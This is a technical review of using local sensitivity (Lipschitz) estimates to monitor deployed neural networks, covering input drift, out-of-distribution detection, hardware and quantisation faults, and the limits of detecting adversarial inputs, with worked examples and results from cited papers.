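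A sensitivity check also has to earn its cost against simpler signals. The table shows how four signals should respond to some typical faults.

| Fault | Live sensitivity | Sensitivity on replay | Distribution of raw inputs | Outputs on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing divides by 50 instead of 100 | About doubles | About doubles | Unchanged | Change |
| Sensor reports in a different unit | May change | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
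| System loads the wrong model version | May change | May change | Unchanged | Usually change |
| Model returns a constant | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Unchanged | Change |
| Inputs move into a steep, untested range | Rises | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Some inputs hit a steep patch between tested ones | Rises there | Unchanged | Little or no change | Unchanged |

A signal that takes less computation can detect most of these faults. The sensitivity check is hardest to replace when inputs fall between tested ones, in a region where the model's output changes sharply, because the inputs look ordinary and the system hasn't changed. The replay test also needs a lower limit on sensitivity to catch a model that returns a constant.

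The comparison should include the classifier's own confidence, which takes almost no extra computation and, like the sensitivity alarm, tends to react near class boundaries. The comparison is fair only at equal false-alarm rates, because any detector can detect faults quickly if its threshold is low enough. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* therefore adjusts each detector to the same average time between false alarms before comparing delays. If confidence and input drift together catch every fault that the sensitivity check does, and just as early, the extra model runs are hard to justify.

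Even if a sensitivity check detects problems that the simpler signals miss, it should run alongside them. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Input monitors are poor at detecting subtle problems such as rare environmental conditions, and output monitors are less reliable when a network is confident but wrong.

### What commercial tools compare

Commercial monitoring tools can track something related to sensitivity without measuring sensitivity itself. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a SageMaker tool that uses feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The tool ranks the features by their attributions in the training data and again in live data. It then calculates how well the two rankings agree, giving more weight to the features that mattered most in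 training. An agreement score of 1 means the rankings are the same, and the tool raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

In AWS's example, a college admissions model relies mainly on test scores in the training data but on class rank in live data. The ranking of the inputs has reversed, so the agreement score is 0.69 and the tool raises an alert. This check would catch a model that has begun to depend on a different input. But the live attributions affect the agreement score only through their order. If a fault doubles every attribution, the order doesn't change and the score stays at 1, so the tool could miss a fault that makes a model twice as sensitive to all its inputs.

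AWS closed the wider product, Model Monitor, to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it. One vendor's documentation doesn't show what the whole market offers. To find out whether a product monitors local sensitivity, a buyer can ask whether it alters live inputs or computes gradients at them, and whether it compares the size of the response with a value from testing. A tool that compares only distributions, predictions or rankings does not measure local sensitivity.

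## What live estimates find that offline tests miss

An offline test covers one version of a model on one set of inputs, so its results go out of date if the inputs shift or the model changes. Wei and Liu name these as the two cases that verification before release cannot handle. Live sensitivity estimates can detect some changes of both kinds but miss others completely.

### Drift toward a steep region

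A fixed model can become less reliable simply because its inputs drift to where it is steep. Landers derives a limit on this effect in a single-author preprint. Let X_t be an input at time t, Ẋ_t the velocity at which it drifts, and r(t) the risk, which is the model's average loss at that time. The variance of r over a deployment of length T is the volatility, and it satisfies

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖² dt.

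E is the average over inputs, and β is a constant that converts changes in output into changes in loss. The product J(X_t)Ẋ_t is the speed at which the model's output changes as the inputs drift. It is large only when the inputs move quickly in a direction where the model is steep.

The proof starts from Wirtinger's inequality, which says that a quantity cannot stray far from its average unless it changes quickly. Here it limits the variance of r to T/π² times the integral of r′(t)². To bound r′(t), Landers assumes that the loss never changes faster than β times the speed of the output:

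|∇g(X_t) · Ẋ_t| ≤ β‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖,

where g(x) is the expected loss at input x. Squaring and averaging then gives the bound.

Suppose inputs drift by 2 units over one year in a direction where the model has a slope of 3, and β is 1. The variance of the risk is then at most 6²/π² ≈ 3.6, so its standard deviation is at most 1.9. If the loss rose as fast as the assumption allows, by 6 over the year, its standard deviation would be 6/√12 ≈ 1.7, which is fairly close to the bound. Halving the slope would halve the bound on the standard deviation.

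The assumption holds when the loss depends on the input only through the model's output. In most real tasks the right answer also varies with the input, so the loss can change while the output stays the same. Landers therefore proves a second version of the bound, with an extra term that the model's steepness does not control.

### A drift score on two real datasets

The monitoring score is the squared drift speed times the squared steepness along the drift, both estimated from blocks of live data. The speed is the distance between the average inputs of successive blocks divided by the time between them, and the steepness is averaged over the inputs in the current block. If the average input moves by 0.5 in a month and the steepness in that direction is 4, the score is 0.5² × 4² = 4. The same movement in a direction with a steepness of 0.4 gives a score of 0.04.

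Landers tested the score on two public datasets. In Air Quality, a network predicts carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city from five gas sensors and three temperature and humidity readings. Its training data cover the first 12 weeks, and its deployment covers 20 two-week blocks. In Tetouan, a network predicts the electricity consumption of part of a Moroccan city from the weather and the calendar. Its training data run from January to April 2017, and its deployment runs from July to December.

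The test compares the score with the squared change in risk from the current block to the next. The table gives Spearman correlations, which equal 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Signal | Air Quality | Tetouan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squared drift speed alone | 0.169 | −0.339 |
| Squared steepness alone | −0.099 | 0.328 |
| Score, current block | 0.044 | 0.218 |
| Score, average of two blocks | 0.307 | 0.305 |
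| Score, average of three blocks | 0.353 | 0.335 |

Only the averaged scores have a clearly positive correlation on both datasets. Landers had a reason to average, since the bound adds up drift over time. But the row for steepness alone is the most relevant to the alarm rule, because the rule ignores drift speed. Steepness alone did not help on Air Quality, but it did about as well as the averaged score on Tetouan.

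The Tetouan results are very uncertain. Each data point needs a three-month average and the month after it, so six months of deployment give at most three points per trained network. Landers trained ten networks, but the weather was the same for all ten. On Air Quality, the two-block average beat drift speed alone by more than its confidence interval, but a correlation of 0.3 is still too weak to justify an expensive response by itself. A high score also predicts only that the risk will change, and it may fall.

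All these correlations come from networks that Landers trained with a penalty on steepness in the expected drift direction. Networks trained without this penalty may give different results.

A third dataset supports the mechanism more strongly, though the experiment concerned training rather than monitoring. The dataset contains three years of readings from 16 ageing gas sensors, with 128 inputs. Landers estimated four drift directions from early batches and penalised steepness along them during training. On later batches, this raised accuracy from 57.6% to 68.0% and cut volatility from 0.65 to 0.34. Penalising steepness in four random directions instead left accuracy at 57.4%. Steepness therefore seems to do harm mainly along the directions in which the data drift.

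*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) proves for a linear setting that a model can show no response to a fixed set of probes and still be sensitive to the shift that occurs in deployment. For example, probes that alter only the first ten of the 128 inputs would miss a steep response to the eleventh. Replay needs stored directions for an exact comparison, but a live check with random probes should keep drawing new ones.

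### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Inputs can also change abruptly, for example if a hospital sends knee scans to a network trained on brain scans. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this case with AUTOMAP, a network that turns raw MRI measurements into images. They trained it on 50,000 brain images and then gave it 5,000 new brain images and 5,000 knee images.

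For each image, they ran the network once on the original measurements and once with random noise added. They divided the change in the output by the size of the noise to estimate sensitivity from a single random probe. They measured how well this estimate separates knee images from brain images using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen knee image has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen brain image. The AUC was 87.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

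The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 99.94%, for a "local Lipschitz-based metric", but that result comes from the variance among four noisy reconstructions, without dividing by the size of the noise. The gap may exist because the noise was proportional to the strength of the measurements. If Bhutto and colleagues scaled the noise to each scan, the variance would also rise with signal strength, which may have differed in the knee scans because they came from different scanners with different settings. A simple check of signal strength might then work just as well, but they don't report that comparison.

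Sensitivity also predicted reconstruction error. For AUTOMAP on brain images, its Spearman correlation with the average error was 0.85. For two other networks, which removed noise from MRI images and filled in sparse CT scans, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.77. On knee images, which were unfamiliar to AUTOMAP, the correlation fell to 0.44, so the estimate is least informative about error on the kind of input where a hospital needs it most.

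Bhutto and colleagues also propose a way to set an alarm threshold. They rank familiar images by sensitivity, remove the most sensitive ones, and calculate the average error of the rest. A radiologist chooses the point at which that error becomes acceptable, and the sensitivity at that point becomes the threshold. A scan above the threshold would go to another reconstruction method.

This design is closer to the alarm rule than Clemont, the live tool that compares pairs of similar inputs, is. But it has no separate reference value and multiplier, and it was tested only on stored images. No direct successor seems to have appeared. Applying the threshold to new kinds of scan would also require care, because it is based on the relation between sensitivity and error in brain images.

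A more recent proposal measures the direction of the response instead of its size. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies continuous normalizing flows, which are generative models that transform each input in many small steps. It measures whether the same probes produce responses in similar directions from one step to the next. The hypothesis is that the responses turn abruptly for unfamiliar inputs. If so, a monitor that tracks only the spectral norm could miss a useful signal.

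### Gradient scores that mostly measure confidence

A larger body of work uses gradients to detect inputs that are unfamiliar to a classifier. Most of these gradients describe how the loss responds to the model's weights, not to its inputs, so this work does not strongly support a sensitivity alarm.

The best-known example is GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021). It measures how steeply a loss changes with the model's weights when the loss's target gives every class the same probability. The result is higher for familiar inputs, so an alarm that triggers on high values would flag those instead of the unfamiliar ones.

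The formula for the last layer shows what the score depends on. Suppose that this layer computes the logits as Wh, where h contains the features from the layer before. With C classes and predicted probabilities p_k, the gradient with respect to W is the product of the vector with entries p_k − 1/C and the vector h. The sum of the absolute values of its entries is therefore

(Σ |h_j|) · (Σ |p_k − 1/C|).

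One factor is the size of the features, and the other measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, which is a form of confidence. With ten classes, this second factor is 0 when all probabilities are equal and 1.8 when one class has probability 1. Neither factor contains a derivative with respect to the input.

On a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, GradNorm reached an average AUC of 86.3%, against 79.3% for the highest predicted probability. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) then tested whether the gradients contributed to this improvement. On small image datasets, GradNorm's confidence factor alone had an AUC of 93.5%, against 90.6% for the complete score. On ImageNet, multiplying the size of the features by another function of the logits gave an AUC of 87.9%, against 86.4% for GradNorm. They conclude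 that gradients may contain useful information, but that existing methods extract nothing from them that simpler calculations can't provide.

Later results further weaken the case for GradNorm. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, compares it with using the model's highest predicted probability as the detection score. The table shows AUC in percent for near images, which resemble the training images, and far images, which do not.

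| Training images | GradNorm, near | Highest probability, near | GradNorm, far | Highest probability, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 80.3 | 69.1 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 73.0 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 85.2 |

GradNorm outperforms other methods only on ImageNet-1K, for images far from the training data, and its performance on CIFAR-10 is close to chance. *GROOD* (2023), which introduces a newer gradient-based detector, reports better results than existing methods on the same benchmark, but the detector's developers ran that comparison themselves.

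More recent work has moved from gradients to curvature, which is how quickly a gradient changes. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, curvature in the most curved direction was 6.1 times as large for unfamiliar images close to the training data as for familiar images, and 16.9 times as large for unfamiliar images far from it. On ImageNet-1K the factors were only 1.7 and 2.8. These results fit the idea that networks are less stable on unfamiliar inputs, but they concern small changes to the weights rather than to the inputs.

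Computing this curvature for every input takes too long, so Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, starts from the curvature with respect to the logits. The diagonal entries of that curvature matrix add up to Σ p_k(1 − p_k), a measure of confidence that Igoe and colleagues had already found in their own gradient score. FOLD combines it with the classifier's weights and rescaled features. Its average AUC is 1.6 points above earlier methods, but part of this success again comes from confidence.

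One older method, like the alarm rule, uses a reference computed offline. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) summarises before release which directions in weight space most affect the predictions on the training data. The method uses that summary to estimate uncertainty at new inputs, and its detection results match or beat those of earlier methods with less computation.

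None of these classifier results shows that input sensitivity detects unfamiliar inputs better than confidence does. The case for using sensitivity is stronger for models that predict quantities or reconstruct images, because they often provide no confidence value.

### When the model or its hardware changes

Retraining can change sensitivity a lot, even with the same data and method. Landers trained ten networks for each task from different random starting points and measured their squared steepness in the drift direction. With ordinary training, the Air Quality networks were similar, with a mean of 0.079 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The Tetouan networks varied much more relative to their mean, with a mean and standard deviation both of 0.024. This spread is another reason to remeasure L_ref after retraining.

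For smaller changes to a system, arithmetic gives a first idea of the effect, though only measurements on the actual model can confirm it.

Fine-tuning often changes only the last layer. If K is the Jacobian of the features and the last layer's weights change by ΔW, the model's Jacobian changes by ΔW · K. If K has spectral norm 10 and ΔW has spectral norm 0.05, sensitivity can rise by at most 0.5. An input with sensitivity 2 can then reach at most 2.5, but one with sensitivity 0.1 can reach 0.6, six times its old value. Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to cause large ratios of new to old sensitivity in regimes where the model used to be flat, and a single reference pooled across regimes would hide them.

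Small increases in steepness across many layers can multiply into a large one. If each of 50 layers becomes 2% steeper, and the steepest directions of successive layers line up, the whole network becomes 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as steep. This is an upper extreme because these directions rarely line up so well.

**Quantisation** stores numbers with fewer bits. For weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, rounding to 4 bits causes a typical error of about 7% of a typical weight, and rounding to 8 bits about 0.4%. If the errors are independent of the weights, the change they cause in a layer's response is, on average, at right angles to the original response. A 7% error then lengthens the response by about 0.2% per layer, or 12% over 50 layers. Rounding may therefore change the outputs noticeably while the sensitivity ratio stays near 1, so comparing outputs is the better test.

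Quantisation, which rounds the values that pass through the network, causes a different problem because it makes the output change in steps. Suppose a model has a slope of 1, its output moves in steps of 0.1, and the probes have length 0.01. Nine in ten probes cause no change, and the tenth causes a jump of 0.1, which gives a quotient of 10. The root-mean-square of the quotients is √10 ≈ 3.2, so an alarm with κ = 2 would fire after quantisation even though the underlying slope is still 1. Probes of length 0.5 would give the correct value of 1.

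**New numerics** can come from a different software library or processor, which may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result because of rounding. One rounding changes a number by less than one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic, but by up to 0.4% in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Such errors hardly affect the slope where it varies smoothly, but they can switch on a ReLU unit that was just below zero. They also act like small input errors for later layers, so the outputs should differ most at inputs where the model is most sensitive. Developers checking a new processor can start with those inputs from their stored data.

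A hardware fault can flip a single bit in a stored weight. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, flipping another turns it into 1, and flipping the last changes it by less than a ten-millionth. A sensitivity check would easily detect the enormous weight if it affects the output at the inputs under test.

A local Lipschitz estimate can miss a flipped sign in a weight. For y = 3a + 4b, the estimate is the length of the gradient, which is 5. If the 3 becomes −3, the length is still 5, but the output at a = b = 1 drops from 7 to 1. A checksum, a short number computed from all the stored weights, detects any single flipped bit in them with very little computation. Processor faults leave the stored weights intact, so detecting these faults requires comparing outputs.

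### Wrong where the model is flat

Sensitivity estimates don't detect errors in regions where the model barely responds to its input. Some of the knee images that Bhutto and colleagues tested had low sensitivity, below 0.6, and high error. These images were unusually bright and filled the whole frame, unlike the brain images in the training data. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.6 or higher would have accepted them all. The researchers could identify the errors only because they had the correct images for comparison.

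The gas-sensor experiment similarly shows that a very steady model can still be inaccurate. Landers also trained a version with a penalty on steepness in every direction. Its volatility was 0.02, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary network, but its accuracy was 50.3%, the lowest of all the versions. Its average loss was lower than the ordinary network's, probably because it was less confident when it was wrong.

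Landers shows why in a stress test with a single input x, which drifts from 0 to 2. The correct label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(1+cx)), and 0 otherwise. When c is 0, this probability is 0.73 for every x. When c is 2, it rises from 0.73 to 0.99 as x drifts. In both cases, the probability for a given x stays the same over time.

With c = 0, the penalty on steepness cut volatility from 0.0092 to almost zero. With c = 2, the model was still nearly flat, with a squared slope of 0.0012, but volatility was 0.0055. The bound without the extra term is about 0.0005 for a slope that small. That bound failed in all 400 runs with the penalty and a positive c, while the version with the extra term held.

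Suppose a completely flat model always gives label 1 a probability of 0.73. With c = 2, its average log loss (the usual loss for classifiers) falls from 0.58 at x = 0 to 0.32 at x = 2, because more of the labels are 1. The variance along the path is 0.0052, close to Landers's result. With c = −1, the actual probability of label 1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.27, and the model's loss would rise from 0.58 to 1.04. Its sensitivity is zero throughout in both cases, so a sensitivity monitor could not distinguish the improvement from the failure.

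Landers's assumption can also fail when a model's output saturates. Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a furnace but cannot return more than 1,000 degrees. At 1,200 degrees, its output is 200 degrees too low and its slope is zero. A lower limit on live sensitivity could catch this fault if the model was never that flat in testing. But many ReLU networks have flat regions where their answers are correct, and a lower limit would cause false alarms there.

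Concept change, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes over time, is even harder to detect. Landers leaves it outside the theory. Suppose a large factory closes in a city where a model predicts electricity consumption from the weather. Consumption is now lower in the same weather, so the model's predictions are too high. But the inputs, the outputs and the Jacobian at each input are the same as they would have been with the factory open, so a monitor that relies only on these quantities cannot detect the change.

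*A review and experimental evaluation of deep learning methods for MRI reconstruction* describes Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator, which can estimate a network's error in some image reconstruction tasks without the true image. It combines the network's sensitivity with the mismatch between its output and its noisy input, and corrects for the expected noise. A network that always returns a blank image has zero sensitivity, but the mismatch is large, so the estimated error is high. The method requires a known noise level and an input that is a noisy version of the desired output, so it doesn't apply to classifiers or forecasting models.

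### Failures that need labelled outcomes

Operators need live inputs with known correct answers to reliably detect three kinds of failure: concept change, errors in flat regions, and mistakes the model has made since release because its training labels were wrong. In all three, the sensitivity ratio can stay at 1 while the error rate is high.

The number of labels needed to detect a change depends on its size. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a random sample of 200 cases contains about 20 errors instead of 10. Chance typically moves the original count of 10 by about 3, so the increase stands out. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% with similar confidence takes about 3,600 cases.

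Labels often arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but in the meantime a sensitivity alarm can show that its model's decisions have become fragile. When labels are expensive, operators should still label some inputs drawn at random from all live traffic. Labelling only inputs that triggered an alarm would miss almost all errors in flat regions, where the model's output barely changes with its input.

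## Why rare adversarial inputs escape the check

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. A sensitivity alarm might catch it, because the alteration works only if a small change in the input changes the output enough to cause an error. But the monitor may not check that request, or its probes may miss the harmful direction. The altered input may also lie in a region where small changes barely affect the output. Even if the alarm fires, it may be one among thousands of false alarms. These four causes need different remedies, and an attacker who knows how the monitor works can get around some of those remedies.

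### Unchecked requests and missed directions

A monitor that checks a random 1% of requests skips any given attack with probability 0.99. With five attacks, the chance that it examines at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. That chance reaches 90% only after about 230 attacks, and the monitor may still fail to recognise an attack it examines. Since an attack may take only one request, the monitor can be sure of examining every attack only if it checks every request.

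Random probes can miss the harmful direction even when the monitor checks the right request. Suppose harmful changes fill a billionth of the ball of radius r around an input. Then 1,000 random probes have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, and it would take almost 700 million probes to have an even chance.

When a model has many inputs, the region beyond a nearby decision boundary can easily be as small as a billionth of the ball. For the colour image with 150,528 input values, a random point in the ball typically lies only r/388 from the centre in the direction of the boundary (the √d bias of random probes has the same cause). If the boundary is flat near the image and six times as far away, at about 1.5% of r, it cuts off only about a billionth of the ball. Random probes almost never cross it, but an attacker who follows the gradient can do so with a change about 65 times smaller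 than a typical probe. Power iteration and the search for a steep pair also follow gradients, so they don't depend on chance in this way.

Clemont, the tool that compares live inputs with each other, has a similar gap. It can catch an altered image if the original or a near copy has also arrived, but an attacker has no reason to send the original. Gupta and colleagues prove that a sequence of decisions without violations does not show that the model is robust, since the pairs of inputs that would reveal a violation may not have occurred.

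### A flat spot beyond the boundary

A monitor that measures sensitivity perfectly can still miss an adversarial input, because the altered input may have ordinary sensitivity. Suppose a classifier has a single input x, and the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is 10 for x up to 0.5, falls steeply to −10 at x = 0.6, and stays there. An attacker changes the answer from A to B by moving an input from 0.48 to 0.62. The slope is zero everywhere within r = 0.01 of 0.62, so the local Lipschitz constant is also zero and the monitor raises no alarm. The estimate is correct, because small sensor errors at 0.62 would not change the answer. The steep section between 0.5 and 0.6 is too far from 0.62 to affect it.

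With a radius of 0.14, the distance the attacker moved the input, the ball around the altered input at 0.62 includes the steep section, where the slope is 200. The balls around the unaltered input at 0.48 and a genuine class B input at 0.7 also include it. If the test set contained inputs like these, L_ref is also 200 and the ratio at the altered input is 1. A larger radius therefore detects the steep section but doesn't separate altered inputs from ordinary ones near a boundary.

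Attacks that stop just across the boundary, say at 0.56, are easier to detect because the model's output still changes sharply there. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer has a reason to go further past the boundary.

### Thousands of false alarms for each attack

Suppose the monitor checks every request, detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If one request in ten million is an attack, ten million requests produce about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. At a million requests a day, reviewers would see about 1,000 alarms a day, with a real attack among them about once every 11 days.

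The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11 million for half of the alarms to be real. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 33 million ordinary requests without a false alarm. The AUC, the usual summary of a detector's performance, is a very poor guide to performance at such low rates.

This problem is much smaller when attacks are common. If one visitor in a hundred tries to fool a face-recognition gate, the same monitor produces 90 true alarms and about 10 false ones per 10,000 visitors.

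### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows about the monitor can look for a change to the input that alters the model's answer while keeping the monitored quantity in its normal range. Staying in that range may not be hard if the alarm uses a ratio, since the attacker only needs an input on the wrong side of the decision boundary in a region where the model's output barely changes. Testing a detector on attacks that weren't designed to evade it therefore shows little about how well it would work against an informed attacker.

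Most published evaluations test detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, examined 14 detectors and found this was true of the vast majority. Their developers showed that the detectors caught those attacks and concluded that the detectors would catch all others. Stronger attacks later broke many of them completely.

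Some developers did test against informed attackers, but apparently not strong ones. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported good detection of handwritten digits altered by a Euclidean distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

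### What reliable detection would imply

Tramèr also proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier that needs no alarm and withstands changes of up to ε/2, which makes such claims easier to judge. A detector is robust at distance ε on an input x if it classifies x correctly without an alarm and, for every altered version within ε, either raises an alarm or still gives the right answer.

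1. Run the detector on the input. If there is no alarm, return its answer.
2. If there is an alarm, search all points within ε/2 for one that causes no alarm, and return the answer for that point.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. Every point in the search lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so any point that causes no alarm has the right answer. The search always finds such a point, because x itself is within reach and causes no alarm.

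Conversely, one can turn a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 into a detector for distance ε by raising an alarm whenever the classifier gives a different answer at some point within ε/2 of the input. Reliable detection at one distance is therefore about as hard as reliable classification at half that distance.

Searching the whole ball is infeasible for a deep network, so the constructed classifier is not practical, and the theorem does not rule out a good detector. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the results are much more likely to be wrong than to reflect a breakthrough that its developers didn't notice.

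Twelve of the 14 detectors failed this check. For example, Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed that their detector had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9. This implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 exists, but the best one known to Tramèr reached 30% at that distance.

The same check would apply to a sensitivity alarm. Suppose the alarm's developers report that it catches 95% of attacks that change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, that it raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, and that the classifier itself errs on 5% of them. The combined error is at most 15%, so the claim implies 85% robust accuracy at 8 steps, and hence a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4 steps. The best such classifier trained without outside data had about 79% when Tramèr wrote, so the developers' claim would need very strong evidence.

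Mathematically proven results fit the theorem closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4 steps and a separately developed detector with 37% at 8 steps.

### Testing margin and sensitivity together

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to this pessimism in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They accept more false alarms in exchange for a guarantee. Their argument links the margin, the Lipschitz constant and the size of the alteration.

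Suppose the original input belongs to class A, with margin m, and an alteration of length at most ε changes the answer to class B, with margin m̂. Consider the logit of B minus the logit of A. It is at most −m at the original input and at least m̂ at the altered one, so it rises by at least m + m̂. If L bounds the sensitivity of the logits between the two points, the logits together move by at most Lε. The difference between two of them then changes by at most √2 · Lε. Therefore

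m + m̂ ≤ √2 · L · ε.

The monitor sees only the altered input and doesn't know m, but m is never negative. Every successful attack within distance ε must therefore satisfy

m̂ ≤ √2 · L · ε.

A monitor that rejects every input whose margin is at or below this limit catches all such attacks, however the attacker found them.

This rule tests margin and sensitivity together, so it can flag inputs that a ratio alarm passes, and vice versa. The examples below use ε = 0.1, L_ref = 1 and κ = 2, and assume that the local sensitivities given are valid bounds.

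| Input | Local sensitivity | Margin | Margin limit | Margin test | Ratio alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Steep but confident | 5 | 20 | 0.71 | Accepts | Fires |
| Flat but near a boundary | 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | Rejects | Silent |

No attack within 0.1 could have produced the steep input, because its margin is far too large. The flat input could be the result of an attack, even though its sensitivity is exactly the same as in testing. An attack can work if the model is steep enough to change the answer within ε, whether or not it is steeper than it was in testing.

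An operator who only needs to protect inputs that would pass the test unaltered can halve the limit. Such an input has a margin m above √2 · Lε/2. This leaves less than √2 · Lε/2 for m̂, so the test rejects the altered version. Tramèr's theorem has the same factor of two.

The guarantee holds only if L is a valid bound. A certified local bound is enough if it covers the ball of radius ε around the live input, because the original input lies in that ball. But with a loose bound of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the margin limit is 141, so the check would reject every input to a classifier with typical margins of about 10.

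Zhang and colleagues tested the fully certified version on SortNet, a type of network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On CIFAR-10, it rejected every attack, but it also rejected 10.5% of ordinary images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. Their discussion gives 35–41% at ε = 0.5, but their results table lists those figures for versions that estimate L locally and lack the full guarantee.

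They also report far fewer false alarms than a rule that rejects any input whose certified radius, m/(√2 · L), is below ε. By these formulas, the two rules are the same. The reported gap at ε = 0.5, 58.5% against 86%, probably comes from how they calculated the radius for the older rule, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Using a local estimate on ordinary networks

Useful global bounds are not available for most trained networks, so Zhang and colleagues also built detectors that estimate L from the live input. The basic version searches within distance ε for a point where the predicted class does as badly as possible. Let s be the margin of that class at the live input and s′ its margin at the point found, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The local estimate is

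L′ = (s − s′) / (√2 · ε),

and the detector rejects the input if s + s′ ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting the estimate turns the right side into s − s′, and the condition becomes s′ ≤ 0. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out. The basic detector rejects an input exactly when its own search finds a different answer within ε.

If an attacker creates an input by changing the original by at most ε, the original lies within ε of that input and the classifier gives it a different answer, so a perfect search would always reject the input. An ordinary input causes a false alarm if the search can change its answer too, so the false-alarm rate measures how fragile the classifier already is.

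A refined version also follows increasing margin from the live input to a nearby point with a high margin, then compares the distance to that point with the margins. It too rejects every input for which the search finds a different answer, and it sometimes rejects others. The table shows its results for VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, an image transformer. All distances are Euclidean, with colour values between 0 and 1.

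| Classifier | ε | Attacks rejected | Attacks rejected and certified | Ordinary images rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 62.4% | 15.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 75.0% | 29.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| VGG16 after adversarial training | 0.5 | 99.6% | Not given | 32.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 63.0% | 3.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 77.5% | 26.6% |

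Zhang and colleagues report 100% detection for both versions of VGG16, with 62–82% of attacks also certified. At ε = 0.5, 100% detection means little because the detector also rejects nearly every ordinary image. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered inputs, cuts these false alarms from 93.6% to 32.2%. The detector is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the more robust classifier, as one would expect from Tramèr's theorem.

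The result for ViT-B/16 at ε = 0.1 is the most attractive for an operator. A2D, an earlier detector that measures how much an input can change before the model's answer does, caught 89.5% of the attacks in the same comparison, with 11.2% false alarms. But the protected distance is tiny. For a 224 by 224 colour image, changing about 650 of the 150,528 values by one step out of 255 is enough to reach it. In a stream with one attack per ten million requests, a 3.6% false-alarm rate would also mean 360,000 false alarms for each attack.

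Computation is a smaller obstacle. The refined detector took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image on one V100 GPU, so checking a million images a day would take about five GPUs. That solves the coverage problem for a service that can wait half a second, but it is too slow for a braking system that receives an image every 50 milliseconds.

The protection also depends on how one measures an alteration. When Zhang and colleagues limited the largest change to any single colour value instead of the alteration's Euclidean length, even a limit of 1.5 steps out of 255 led to false alarms on 80% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

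### What the local estimate leaves uncertified

A local estimate can be too low, so Zhang and colleagues count a rejection as certified only if L′ is high enough. For the basic detector, the condition is

L′ ≥ (m + m̂) / (√2 · d),

where d is the distance between the original and the altered input. Both m and d depend on the original, which a live monitor never sees. Researchers can therefore calculate the certified share in an experiment, but an operator can't tell whether a particular live input meets the condition.

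Meeting the condition also guarantees little about future attacks. If it holds, the detector's search has found a different answer, so the detector rejects the input anyway. The certificate shows why the detector caught this attack, but only a valid upper bound on L can guarantee that it will catch the next one. At ε = 0.1 on VGG16, a quarter of the attacks in the table were rejected without meeting the refined detector's condition, and the experiment is the only evidence that such attacks will fail.

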